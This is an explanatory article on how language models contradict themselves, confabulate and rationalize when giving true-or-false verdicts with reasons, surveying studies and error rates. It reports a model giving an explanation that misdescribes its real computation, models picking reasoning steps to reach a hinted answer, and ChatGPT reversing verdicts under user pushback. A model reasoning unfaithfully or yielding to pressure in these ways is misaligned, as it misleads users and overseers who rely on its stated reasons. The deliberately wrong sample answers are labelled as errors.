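# Self-contradiction and backward reasoning when language models answer true-or-false questions with a justification

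## The parts of a true-or-false answer and the ways they can disagree

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. People often ask a chatbot whether a statement is true and why. The reply has two parts. The verdict is the word "true" or "false" (or "yes" or "no"). The justification is the reasons the reply gives for the verdict, which may come before or after it.

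Usually the verdict and the justification agree, but sometimes a reply begins with "true" and then shows that the statement is false. Other replies prove a similar but different statement, rely on a made-up fact, or reword the statement and present that as a reason. These failures look alike on a quick reading, and researchers don't share one vocabulary for them, so it helps to work through a very simple statement slowly.

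### How a language model writes

A model writes in tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model takes all the text so far, including the question, computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one and adds it to the end. Then it repeats the step with a text that is one token longer. Researchers call a model that works this way autoregressive. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, write the rule as a product of probabilities, which in expanded form reads:

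p(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Here x₁ is the first token, x₂ is the second, and the bar means "given". Each factor is the probability of one token given only the tokens before it.

Autoregressive models, still the dominant kind according to *Diffusion Language Models* (2026), "cannot revise earlier tokens once sampled" (*Can You Detect the Difference?*, 2025). Such a model can write "wait, that is wrong" and argue the other way from there on, but the mistaken words stay in the text, and every later token still depends on them. Diffusion models instead start from a row of blanks and fill it in over many passes, so a reason late in the text can settle before a verdict at the beginning.

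A model that writes one token at a time can still plan ahead. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers looked inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku while it finished a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its internal state held candidate rhymes such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" concept, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. A word can therefore shape the text that comes before it, and a verdict may do the same.

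### Verdict first or reasons first

The two parts of a reply can come in either order. In an answer-first reply the verdict precedes the justification, and in a reason-first reply it follows. Write Q for the question, A for the verdict and R for the reasons, and the product rule shows what the order changes:

- Answer-first: p(A | Q) · p(R | Q, A)
- Reason-first: p(R | Q) · p(A | Q, R)

An answer-first model gives its verdict based only on the question, before writing any reasoning, which Yu and colleagues describe as a forced early commitment. Any working-out the verdict needs must therefore happen inside the model, without written intermediate steps. The model then writes its reasons with the verdict already in its context.

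A chain of thought is step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, prints two replies to a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until somebody grinds it, and sits dry until somebody drowns it. The answer-first reply opens with "sugar cube" and then defends that answer line by line. Because sugar is white, the reply has to add that a cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. The reason-first reply works through the lines, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and then answers that it is a coffee bean.

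These replies are adapted from real ones as illustrations, so they don't show how often either problem occurs. Even the better reply has a flaw, since it says the pencil and the candle "seem to fit well" but gives a reason that counts against them. Writing the reasons before the answer doesn't guarantee good reasoning.

A reasoning model can also combine the two orders. It may write pages of reasoning and then a short reply that gives the verdict first, followed by a sentence or two of explanation. A user who sees only the short reply will think the model answered first, although the verdict came after the reasoning.

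### What would justify "true", and what would justify "false"

The example here is the false statement "Every number divisible by 2 is divisible by 4", where "number" means whole number. It is useful because a reader can check every step of every answer, but it is far too easy to test a strong model. The *International AI Safety Report* records that reasoning systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level in 2025.

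Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, give the general form of such a claim. It has conditions H and a proposition P, and it holds when every x that meets H also makes P true. A counterexample is an x that meets H but makes P false, and one is enough to make the answer "false". Here H is "divisible by 2" and P is "divisible by 4". The number 6 is a counterexample because it is divisible by 2 (6 = 2 × 3) but leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4.

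The justification should include the check that a proposed counterexample works. Corcoran (2005), in *Counterexamples and Proexamples*, points out that producing a counterexample doesn't demonstrate that it is one. If the claim is that every even number is a multiple of 4, "Consider 6" leaves the reader to check that 6 is even and not a multiple of 4. Corcoran adds that a counterexample isn't strictly necessary, since other arguments can show that a universal claim is false. For example, one could reason that if every even number were a multiple of 4, the difference between any two even numbers would also be a multiple of 4, but neighbouring even numbers differ by 2.

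Justifying "true" for a claim about every number takes an argument that covers every number, and a list of examples is not enough. The textbook chapter *Disproof* computes n² − n + 11 for every n from −3 to 10, and all fourteen results are prime. At n = 11 the result is 121, which is 11 × 11, so it is not prime. Misleading support is even easier to collect for the divisibility statement, because infinitely many numbers fit it (4, 8, 12, 16 and so on). *The teaching of proof* describes students who argue from examples when they have to justify a general claim, beginning "Yes, because for example".

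The converse, that every number divisible by 4 is divisible by 2, is true and can be proved with a general argument. The Math Doctors' *Converse, Inverse, and Contrapositive* gives a one-line proof. Any multiple of 4 is 4k for some whole number k, and 4k = 2(2k), which is a multiple of 2. This covers every case because k can be any whole number.

When the claim says "some" instead of "every", one example is enough to prove it, but disproving it requires a general argument. The number 6, for instance, proves "Some even number is not divisible by 4".

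### Five answers to one question

*Disproof* opens by pointing out that if you were asked to prove a false statement, no correct proof could exist. The same holds for a model that has just written "True, because" about the false divisibility statement. It can still withdraw the verdict, but any defence of it must contain an error, which can occur in only a limited number of places. Below are one sound answer and four that fail.

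| Answer | Are the reasons true? | Does the verdict follow from them? | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| "False, because 6 is a counterexample" | Yes | Yes | Sound |
| "True, 6 is divisible by 2 but not by 4" | Yes | No, they refute it | Argument for the opposite |
| "True, because every multiple of 4 is even" | Yes | No | Converse error |
| "True, because even numbers are multiples of 4" | No | Yes, trivially | Restatement |
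| "True, for instance 6 is 4 times 2" | No | Only in appearance | Confabulation |

The two middle columns come from *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which sorts written reasoning by whether all its premises are true and whether its conclusion follows from them. Reasoning that meets both conditions is sound. It is called non-entailment if the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow, and confabulation if it has a false premise but its conclusion follows. Reasoning with both faults is called hallucination, which is narrower than the word's everyday meaning.

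The reasons in "True, 6 is divisible by 2 but not by 4" are correct, but any reader who saw them without the first word would conclude "false". This is the most extreme form of non-entailment. *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection* (Liu, Sanyal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the models of that period. A model was asked who "he" is in a sentence about a guard who was a big fan of a writer "because he was the best at writing romantic novels". The model explained in its reasoning that the guard admired the writer's novels, but it answered that "he" is the guard.

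The converse error is also non-entailment, but a milder case. Every multiple of 4 is even, but that doesn't settle whether 6 is a multiple of 4. This answer and one whose justification supports the opposite verdict are both mismatches, meaning that the justification fails to support the verdict given, but only the second justification refutes that verdict.

The grid's two questions can't identify restatement. "Even numbers are multiples of 4" is a false premise from which the verdict follows, so it would be classed as confabulation. Now suppose the statement had been the true one, that every number divisible by 4 is divisible by 2, and the model had written "True, because multiples of 4 are even". The premise is true and the conclusion follows, so the answer would be classed as sound, although a doubter has learned nothing from it. Identifying restatement requires a third question, whether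 the reasons add anything to the statement. Liu and colleagues call this fault by its traditional name, begging the question, where the premises assume the conclusion they should support.

The answer "True, for instance 6 is 4 times 2" uses a false product (4 times 2 is 8) to turn the counterexample into a supporting case. Cox and colleagues show a similar invention, in which a model judging whether a sentence about sports was plausible wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then gave the wrong verdict. The arithmetic answer has both faults, since one example wouldn't prove a claim about every number even if the example were real, but it counts as confabulation here because the false fact is what makes it persuasive.

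### Correct, consistent, faithful

Correctness, consistency and faithfulness are easy to confuse. An answer is correct if its verdict matches the facts. It is consistent if its parts agree with one another, whether or not they are right. It is faithful to the degree that the written reasons reflect what produced the verdict. In the standard account of faithfulness, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and doubt that anyone will ever find a strictly faithful explanation.

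An answer can have any one of the three without the other two. To see this one has to stipulate what went on inside the model:

- Correct only: a model has met the statement in a list of falsehoods and recalls that it is false, then writes "False, because every even number is a multiple of 4". The reason supports the opposite verdict and had no part in producing it.
- Consistent only: a model writes "True, because even numbers are multiples of 4" when what moved it to "true" was a hint in the user's question.
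- Faithful only: a model writes "True, because every multiple of 4 is even", and its internal computation really did swap the two halves of the statement. The verdict is wrong and the reason doesn't support it, but the reason is an accurate report of how the model got there.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, hold that self-consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The last case seems to conflict with this, mostly because they use "self-consistency" in a different sense. Much of what they call self-consistency is a pattern across several outputs. Researchers alter the question and check whether the new answer is the one the old explanation would lead them to expect. An explanation that fails such a test gives a poor account of the model. The test doesn't check whether the reasons in a single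 answer logically support its verdict, and a faithful explanation can lack that support if the model reasoned badly.

A model's answer can be correct and consistent with its explanation even when the explanation doesn't faithfully describe how the model reached it. Anthropic's researchers observed this when they traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out the steps. One internal path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

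Nobody could have discovered this by reading the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness because a person who rates an explanation is rating its plausibility. Unlike correctness and consistency, faithfulness can't be checked from the text and some arithmetic. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes every method of assessing it as a proxy that rests on its own assumptions.

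### Three meanings of "reasoning in the wrong direction"

People who complain that a model "reasons in the wrong direction" may mean any of three things.

**Toward the opposite verdict.** The reasons support the opposite of the stated verdict, as in "True, 6 is divisible by 2 but not by 4". A LessWrong post, *Why does ChatGPT think mammoths were alive in December*, collects examples, most of them from GPT-4. In one, the author asked ChatGPT whether two statements were both false: that the earth revolves around the sun and that chameleons are mammals. ChatGPT replied that both were false and then marked the first one true. The author guesses that the reply copied the grammar of the question, and that after "Both statements are" almost the only natural continuation was "false". This fits how autoregressive models write, but one user selected the transcripts, so they are not evidence of how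 often this happens.

In post-hoc rationalization, a model settles on a verdict first and then generates reasons to support it. Anthropic's researchers observed this in Claude when they gave it a hard calculation with a hint about the result, and it sometimes chose intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted number. This can happen even when the reply gives its reasons first, because the verdict may have been settled before the first word, which Cox and colleagues call a pre-committed answer. Working backward isn't always a fault. A mathematician who suspects that a statement is true and then looks for a proof is also working from verdict to reasons, and if the proof is valid, it doesn't matter that the verdict came first.

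**From the conclusion of a conditional to its premise.** The divisibility statement says that if a number is divisible by 2, then it is divisible by 4. "Every multiple of 4 is even" goes from the "then" part to the "if" part. This is a logical error regardless of the order in which the answer was written or what happened inside the model.

A single answer can go wrong in more than one of these senses. "True, because every multiple of 4 is even" reverses the conditional, which is visible in the text. It may also rationalize a verdict the model had already reached, but checking that requires an experiment.

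## A verdict that the reasons contradict

A mismatch is a verdict that its justification either refutes or fails to support. To tell which, cover the verdict, read only the reasons, and work out what verdict they lead to. Write V for the covered verdict, spelled out as a claim such as "the statement is true", and R for all the reasons together, along with the meanings of the words in them. There are four possible results:

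- R implies V. There is no mismatch, even if some of the reasons are false.
- R implies neither V nor its opposite. This is a mismatch but not a contradiction. The converse error belongs here.
- R implies the opposite of V. The answer contradicts itself.
- R contains two reasons that can't both be true. In formal logic such a set implies every claim, including V and its opposite, so covering the verdict is no help. The contradiction is inside the justification.

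This test works well on the ChatGPT transcripts mentioned earlier, in which a user asked whether two statements were both false. One pair was "Lego is generally fun to play with" and "143 is a composite number". ChatGPT answered that both were false, giving as its reasons that most people do find Lego fun and that 143 is 11 × 13. A reader who saw only those reasons would conclude that both statements are true, so the reasons contradict the verdict. When the user added a third statement, that chameleons are mammals, ChatGPT answered that all three were false and wrote "True, so this is false" after each of the first two.

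Another reply was wrong but did not contradict itself. The statements were that chameleons are mammals and that 30031 is not prime. ChatGPT again answered that both were false, and its reasons were that chameleons are reptiles and that 30031 is prime. Those reasons support the verdict, but the second is false because 30031 is 59 × 509. The user reports that ChatGPT normally had no trouble with this number. This is confabulation, and a check for contradictions alone would miss it.

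The same user's question about whether mammoths were alive in December is harder to classify. ChatGPT answered yes and explained that mammoths lived until about 11,700 years ago. That date contradicts the answer if "December" means last December but supports it if "December" means any December, so the test only works once the statement has a fixed meaning.

### Does copied grammar explain it?

The user guessed that copying the question's grammar had left ChatGPT with no natural way to say that only one statement was false. "Both statements are neither both true nor both false" is accurate, but hardly anyone writes like that.

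A different question gives this guess some support. The user asked whether "Black-capped" range more over Korea or China, leaving out the name of the bird. Black-capped kingfishers live in both countries, mostly in China. ChatGPT instead assumed the question was about black-capped chickadees, which are North American, and answered that they "range more over Korea". It always answered correctly when the user told it not to echo the question, and always wrongly when the user banned the verb "to be", which ruled out phrases such as "are native to". The trials were informal, though, and the user admits that some wrong answers dropped the word "more" and so didn't copy the question exactly.

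The grammar explanation also has a problem when applied to true and false statements. Three of the five replies of that kind start with "Yes", so ChatGPT had given its verdict before it reached the words "both statements are". It could just as easily have written "No, only the second is false". Early commitment to a verdict would explain those three replies better than grammar does.

Because these examples were hand-picked, they don't show how often a model contradicts itself. To measure that, researchers have to choose the questions before they see the answers. The examples are also old, and the user found that GPT-5 correctly answered all but one of the questions that GPT-4 had failed.

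### What the early rates counted

Liu and colleagues did this with three models released between 2022 and 2024. They asked the models what a word in a short sentence referred to, usually which of two people a pronoun meant, rather than whether a statement was true or false. The sentences came from WinoBias and WinoGender, which test for social bias, and WinoGrande, which tests common sense.

They class an answer as self-contradictory if it fits any of three types. Let a be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if wrong, and let rᵢ be 1 if the i-th reasoning step is correct and 0 if wrong.

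- Type 1, correct reasoning with a wrong answer: rᵢ = 1 for every i, and a = 0
- Type 2, wrong reasoning with a correct answer: rᵢ = 0 for some i, and a = 1
- Type 3, reasoning that conflicts with itself: rᵢ contradicts rⱼ for some i ≠ j

Their Type 3 example is about a cleaner who got mad at a farmer "because she brought lots of dirt". The model first wrote that the farmer brought the dirt. It then reasoned that "she" must be the cleaner, because the cleaner was the one who got mad.

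The researchers took 50 questions from each collection and asked for the answer first in some runs and the reasoning first in others. In half of the runs, the prompt also contained six worked examples. This produced 1,800 answers. The table gives the percentage they classed as self-contradictory, with the answer-first figure before the slash and the reason-first figure after it. Each answer accounts for two percentage points.

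| Model | Worked examples | WinoBias | WinoGender | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | None | 28 / 34 | 60 / 40 | 30 / 16 |
| GPT-3.5 | Six | 32 / 38 | 26 / 22 | 18 / 20 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 48 / 46 | 42 / 26 | 24 / 30 |
| Mistral 7B | Six | 50 / 44 | 26 / 32 | 26 / 30 |
| Claude 3 Opus | None | 10 / 64 | 12 / 20 | 6 / 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Six | 10 / 8 | 2 / 6 | 4 / 4 |

In the answer-first runs, higher accuracy correlated with fewer flagged answers (−0.63), and Claude 3 Opus had the lowest rates. But these rates overstate how often the models contradicted themselves, because the three types cover much more than contradiction.

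Type 1, where every step is true but the answer is false, is always a mismatch because valid reasoning never leads from true steps to a false conclusion. The steps may still not refute the answer. In one case, a carpenter had to hire an assistant "because he was a friend of a friend". The model answered that "he" was the carpenter, giving as its reason that the carpenter did the hiring. That reason is true, but it isn't evidence for either reading of "he".

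The reasons and verdict in a Type 2 answer do not always conflict. Suppose a model says the divisibility statement is "False, because 10 is divisible by 2 but leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4". The remainder is actually 2. The answer is Type 2 because it has a correct verdict and a wrong step, but its reasons still support its verdict.

Most of the flagged answers were Type 2. Liu and colleagues looked more closely at 2,126 answers from GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, all answer-first with worked examples. On the WinoBias sentences in which the stereotype points to the right person, they flagged 196 of GPT-3.5's 353 answers, or 56%. About 80% of those 196 begged the question, and none had steps that contradicted each other. Across the other sets of answers, Type 3 made up between 1% and 21% of what they flagged. (The breakdowns for the two models on WinoGrande are identical to three decimal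 places, so one of them may be a copying error.)

Claude 3 Opus got 45 of the 50 questions right, and the researchers flagged 32 of its answers (64%), so at least 27 of the flagged answers were correct. At most five of them could be cases where the reasons pointed to the right answer but the model gave the wrong one.

The definition also leaves out some real contradictions, such as "True, because 7 is divisible by 2 but not by 4". The reason is false, the verdict is wrong, and the reason, if true, would refute the verdict. The wrong step rules out Type 1, the wrong answer rules out Type 2, and Type 3 doesn't apply because no two steps conflict.

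### When the reply takes its verdict back

The reply "True. Wait, 6 is a counterexample, so false." contains both verdicts, and it contradicts itself unless "wait" retracts the first one.

*Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed rule. It counts two claims as a contradiction only if they concern the same thing under the same conditions, they can't both be true, and the model hasn't explicitly rejected or corrected either one by the end of the reply. Hedged alternatives such as "possibly late Shang" don't count, and neither do plain mistakes.

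By that rule the reply is consistent. "Wait" withdraws "true", the verdict that remains is "false", and the counterexample supports it. Small changes to the wording give a different result:

| Reply | Verdict at the end | Contradiction? |
|---|---|---|
| "True. Wait, 6 is a counterexample, so false." | False | No, the reply withdraws "true" |
| "True. 6 is a counterexample, so false." | Both stand | Yes, between the two verdicts |
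| "True. 6 is divisible by 2 but not by 4." | True | Yes, the reasons refute it |
| "True. Wait, 6 is a counterexample. So, true." | True | Yes, the reasons refute it |

The second reply is the hardest to classify, since a generous reader might take "so false" as a correction. Wang and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a reply first identifies an artefact as one kind of bronze vessel and then gives a different kind as its final answer. They count that as a contradiction because the reply leaves the conflict between the two unresolved.

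In *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, Santano (2026) reaches the same result for the first reply, but by comparing the answer with the final conclusion of the reasoning. Santano considers it normal for reasoning to explore several directions before settling on one. Liu and colleagues' three types have no exception for withdrawn claims, so someone who counted the opening "True" as a step could class the reply as Type 3.

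When a reply opens with "true" and ends with "false", its score depends on which word the researchers' program records as the verdict, because the justification contradicts the first but agrees with the last. Even if the program records "false", the reply is flawed, since a reader who stops at the first word gets the wrong verdict. Wang and colleagues would mark the reply for a separate fault they call chain-of-thought leakage, in which working and self-correction appear in the text meant for the user.

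### Rates for models of 2026

Wang and colleagues applied their rule to 25 recent model configurations. Each answered 2,415 questions about images twice, once directly and once after writing a chain of thought. Only the reply to the user counted, so conflicts inside a separate chain of thought didn't affect the score. These are some of the results, as the percentage of replies that contained a contradiction:

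| Model | Direct answer | After a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.18 | 0.44 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Seed-2.1-Pro | 1.25 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 9.83 | 1.08 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 26.87 | 34.49 |

Models contradicted themselves in an average of 2.74% of replies across all 25 configurations and both modes. The rate was around or below 1% for the strongest models and more than 25% for the smallest model.

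The researchers chose questions that tend to provoke bad replies, so contradictions should be rarer in ordinary use. But they counted conflicts inside leaked working as leakage, not contradiction, which lowers the figures. Most of the questions did not involve true-or-false statements. The lowest rates reflect very few contradictions, since 0.14% of 2,415 replies is about three.

Santano reports rates between 0% and 26% for three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and gpt-oss-120b, on existing tests of AI safety. These are rates of inconsistency in a broad sense, which covers six subtypes. Santano's scanner, a language model with written instructions, checks for them in a fixed order and assigns the first that fits:

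1. Absent reasoning: the text doesn't engage with the question.
2. Contradictory reasoning: the reasoning argues for incompatible conclusions before the answer.
3. Apparent confusion: the reasoning is incoherent without opposing itself.
4. Reasoning reversal: the reasoning concludes one thing and the answer commits to another.
5. Reasoning abandonment: the answer ignores specific points that the reasoning raised.
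6. Perfunctory reasoning: the reasoning is too thin to have produced the answer.

Only two kinds of flagged reasoning are contradictions in the sense used here. In reasoning reversal, the reasons point away from the answer, and in contradictory reasoning, they conflict with each other. Both were rare. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of flagged cases, 26%, on multiple-choice questions about which stage of its development a given text came from, but most of those cases were perfunctory reasoning. Google's interface returned only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, which may be why it looked thin. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, most of the flagged cases on two of the tests were absent reasoning. In Santano's example, the model answered "No" to a question about itself, with no reasoning.

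One of the reversals is a real contradiction in a 2026 model. Gemini had to identify where a piece of software configuration came from. According to the summary, it first leaned towards pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It then noted that the question itself looked like part of a test and ended by leaning towards "testing / evaluation", but its answer was pretraining.

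Abandoning a plan made in the reasoning is a weaker fault than contradicting the reasoning. When a user asked gpt-oss-120b whether to speed up drilling that would probably kill any organisms nearby, the model planned in its reasoning to decline a direct recommendation and considered adding some general remarks about ethics. Its reply was only a refusal, which omitted those remarks but didn't conflict with anything in the reasoning.

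### How well models detect contradictions

The 2026 figures depend on language models acting as judges, because tens of thousands of replies are too many to read by hand. Researchers usually score a judge by F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of flagged cases that are real and recall R is the share of real cases that the judge flags.

Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to find the answers that they had classed as self-contradictory. GPT-4's best method, checking each answer for one named fault at a time, reached an F1 of 52.2% on GPT-3.5's answers to WinoBias sentences that go against the stereotype. Four computer science students, working with the same definitions and examples on 150 of these items, averaged 66.7%. Even the students' score is low for sentences that anyone can understand. The category itself seems hard to apply, as one would expect if it mixes contradictions with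 other faults.

The researchers also tried something close to covering the verdict. They removed the conclusion from the reasoning, gave GPT-4 the question and what remained, and checked whether the answer changed. On the same GPT-3.5 answers, the F1 was only 20.8%. They explain that reasoning which begs the question leads back to the original answer, so the method misses it. That is a weakness if the aim is to catch every kind of bad reasoning, but begging the question isn't a contradiction, so a test for contradictions shouldn't flag it. For Mistral 7B, whose flagged answers included many more of Types 1 and 3, the same method reached 58.4% and did better than checking for named faults.

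GPT-4 was especially poor at spotting steps that conflict with each other. Its F1 for Type 3 was never higher than 28.4%.

Newer judges also have trouble detecting contradictory reasoning. Santano tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 60 transcripts, many of them edited to contain a particular fault. Overall, 96% of its alarms were correct and it caught 71% of the inconsistent transcripts, but it correctly identified none of the five with contradictory reasoning. Five is a small sample, and Santano suggests that the edits may have been too subtle. Wang and colleagues used Seed-2.0-Pro as their judge and compared it with human labels on 2,500 replies. Its F1 for contradiction was 62.5%, the best of the judges they tried, while every judge scored above 90% for leaked working. Human labels confirmed only about 54% of the replies it marked as contradictory, so a difference of half a percentage point between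 two strong models means very little.

Models also have trouble judging justifications they wrote themselves. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked each of ten models to write an answer with a particular kind of rationale, and later asked the same model whether the result was of that kind. They scaled agreement so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the task was to give a right answer for a wrong reason, the average was 0.58. GPT-4o scored 1.00, while the newer GPT-5 scored −0.05. A low score may mean that the model failed to recognise a bad reason or that it failed to write one.

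### Different verdicts in different answers

A model may answer "true" to a question in one conversation and "false" in another, giving reasons that support its verdict each time. This failure is different from a mismatch between a verdict and its reasons, and measuring it requires several answers to the same question.

Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, collected 719 hypotheses from 127 articles in business journals. They asked ChatGPT ten times, with the same prompt, whether each hypothesis was true or false, and compared its verdicts with what the article had found. Accuracy rose from 76.5% with GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 to 80% with GPT-5 mini in mid-2025.

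The study became known for a figure of 73%. Washington State University's press release, *AI gets a D*, says that ChatGPT "consistently estimated only 73% of the statements accurately". That figure is the share of hypotheses, 72.9%, that ChatGPT got right all ten times in 2025. The other 27% includes 13.9% that it got wrong all ten times, so its verdict stayed the same for 86.8% of the hypotheses and changed at least once for 13.2%. In 2024 it changed for 19.8%.

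Some changes are to be expected, because a model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. If it has probability p of answering "true" each time, and the runs are independent, the chance that k runs all agree is

pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model answers "true" with probability p = 0.9, all ten runs will give the same verdict about 35% of the time, so the verdict will change at least once about 65% of the time. We would expect the five-to-five splits that Cicek describes in the press release when p is close to one half.

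Stable verdicts can also come from a tendency to answer "true". In 2025, ChatGPT correctly judged only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the research hadn't supported, so it usually called them true. This makes its overall accuracy of 80% less impressive than it looks. Even if ChatGPT had been right about every supported hypothesis, it could have reached 80% only if at least 76% of the hypotheses were supported, in which case a program that always answered "true" would have scored at least 76%. Cicek and colleagues correct for guessing by assuming that a guess is right half the time, which lowers 80% to 60%, but this doesn't account for the imbalance between supported and unsupported hypotheses.

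The study didn't examine justifications, so it can't show how often ChatGPT's reasons contradicted its verdicts. The authors also note that a published result doesn't guarantee that a hypothesis is true or false.

An earlier experiment found that models tended to answer "false". Song, Yu and Yoon (2024), in *Large Language Models are Skeptics*, gave models a passage of text and a yes-or-no question about it. The models then judged two statements separately, one that the answer was "yes" and one that it was "no". Exactly one of the two is true, but the models often rejected both. When the question was whether quartz could be useful to humans if plants died off and there was no oxygen, ChatGPT answered "False" to both statements, with a different argument each time.

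Over 2,290 questions, each with one true and one false statement, ChatGPT (a 2023 version of GPT-3.5) wrongly rejected 47% of the true statements and wrongly accepted 22% of the false ones. For GPT-4 the figures were 26% and 18%. ChatGPT rejected 1,068 true statements and about 1,778 false ones, so it must have contradicted itself by rejecting both statements in at least 556 of the 2,290 pairs, or 24%. For GPT-4 the minimum is about 7%.

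The two studies found opposite biases, so models have no general tendency to agree or disagree. The tasks were very different. One asked ChatGPT to predict research findings without any text to consult, and the other supplied a passage. Wording also affects the results. When Song and colleagues had each model rewrite the passage and the query before judging, ChatGPT wrongly rejected fewer true statements, but the number GPT-4 wrongly rejected rose from 585 to 1,029.

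*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) introduces a benchmark of elementary tasks, some with images, and reports that leading models of late 2026 can still fail at tasks that people find simple. A model has to succeed in all k attempts at a task, not just one, and also on close variants of it. Like the 72.9% in the Washington State study, the benchmark measures whether a model is right every time, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer also fails.

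Consistency doesn't guarantee reliability. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that models with higher agreement scores, their measure of consistency, more often repeated clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. This held even after they adjusted for differences in benchmark performance. The finding is a correlation among ten models in one field, so it doesn't show that consistency causes errors.

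Verdicts can also change within a single conversation. *Confidently Wrong about Elementary Logic* (JSO, 2026), a note on a York University website, prints a full exchange from July 2026 with a paid version of ChatGPT. JSO asked whether this argument was sound: either there is nothing or there is something; it is not the case that there is nothing; therefore there is something. ChatGPT said yes, because both premises were true. When JSO asked whether it was sure about the premises, it said no and called the argument circular. JSO then demanded a yes or a no on soundness, and it answered "No", because nobody had independently demonstrated the second premise. Finally, JSO asked whether it was claiming that the premise was false. ChatGPT said that the premise was true, withdrew its "no" and called the argument sound.

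The final reply doesn't contradict itself, since it openly takes back the earlier verdict. The "No" before it doesn't follow from the reason given, because soundness requires premises to be true, not demonstrated. JSO supplied no new facts between the changes but challenged nearly every answer, so ChatGPT may simply have been giving way. It also gave way on a point where it had a reasonable case. It had written "something exists" as ∃x(x = x), a common formula for this in logic, but agreed that this was an error when JSO objected.

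## Stating the verdict before working it out

Some of the ChatGPT replies described earlier began with "Yes" and then listed facts that called for "no". One explanation is that the model had to write its verdict before doing any working. The argument has three premises:

1. When asked a yes-or-no question, the model writes "yes" or "no" first.
2. Some questions take more steps, each depending on the last, than the model can carry out while computing one token.
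3. Once the verdict is in the text, the model continues in a way that fits it.

The first two premises imply that the verdict on such a question is partly a guess. Together with the third, they imply that a wrong guess will lead to a false justification. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) made this argument in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* and designed an experiment around it. They use "snowballing" to mean that an early mistake leads a model to make further mistakes that it wouldn't otherwise make.

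### The snowballing experiment

The researchers gave ChatGPT (the model GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 three sets of 500 questions:

- Primes: is a given number prime? The numbers were 500 randomly chosen primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the answer was always yes.
- Senators: did any US senator represent a given state and attend a given college? The answer was always no.
- Flights: given a list of 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, can a traveller get from one named city to another? The answer was always no.

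The researchers chose these questions because a model that answers one wrong can justify its verdict only with a specific false claim about a factorization, a senator or a flight. They then asked the same model about that claim alone in a new session, and counted the claim as snowballed if the model rejected it.

The results supported the first premise. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of GPT-4's replies and 98.40% of ChatGPT's. Many of the other replies gave a verdict within a few words.

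| Questions | ChatGPT: wrong verdicts | ChatGPT: false claims it later rejected | GPT-4: wrong verdicts | GPT-4: false claims it later rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 67.8% | 36.9% | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 68.6% | 87.0% | 74.3% |
| Flights | 82.0% | 96.6% | 88.4% | 94.3% |
| Average | 60.13% | 67.37% | 83.40% | 87.03% |

Average accuracy was therefore 39.87% for ChatGPT and 16.6% for GPT-4. ChatGPT's average of 67% for rejected claims hides a wide spread, since it rejected nearly all of its invented flights but only about a third of its invented factors. (The paper gives the count behind ChatGPT's 68.6% as 98 out of 153, which is 64.1%, so one of those numbers is wrong.)

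### What the models made up

GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. But 13 × 745 is 9,685 and 13 × 744 is 9,672, so 13 is not a factor of 9,677. When the researchers asked separately whether 13 is a factor, GPT-4 answered that it is not.

GPT-4 also wrote that 10,733 is 3 × 3,577 (actually 10,731) and that 9,791 is 13 × 751 (actually 9,763). All three products are close to the number being factored but have the wrong last digit. GPT-4 seems to have picked a small factor and then written an approximate quotient.

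The false flights are similar. When GPT-4 was asked whether a traveller could get from city F to city I, it gave the route F–H–K–G–B–I. Four of those five flights were on the list. The fifth, from K to G, joined two groups of cities that had no flights between them.

In the senator set, GPT-4 answered that John P. Hale of New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania. It correctly wrote that he graduated from Bowdoin College, then added that he later went to Penn's law school. When asked separately for his alma mater, it named only Bowdoin.

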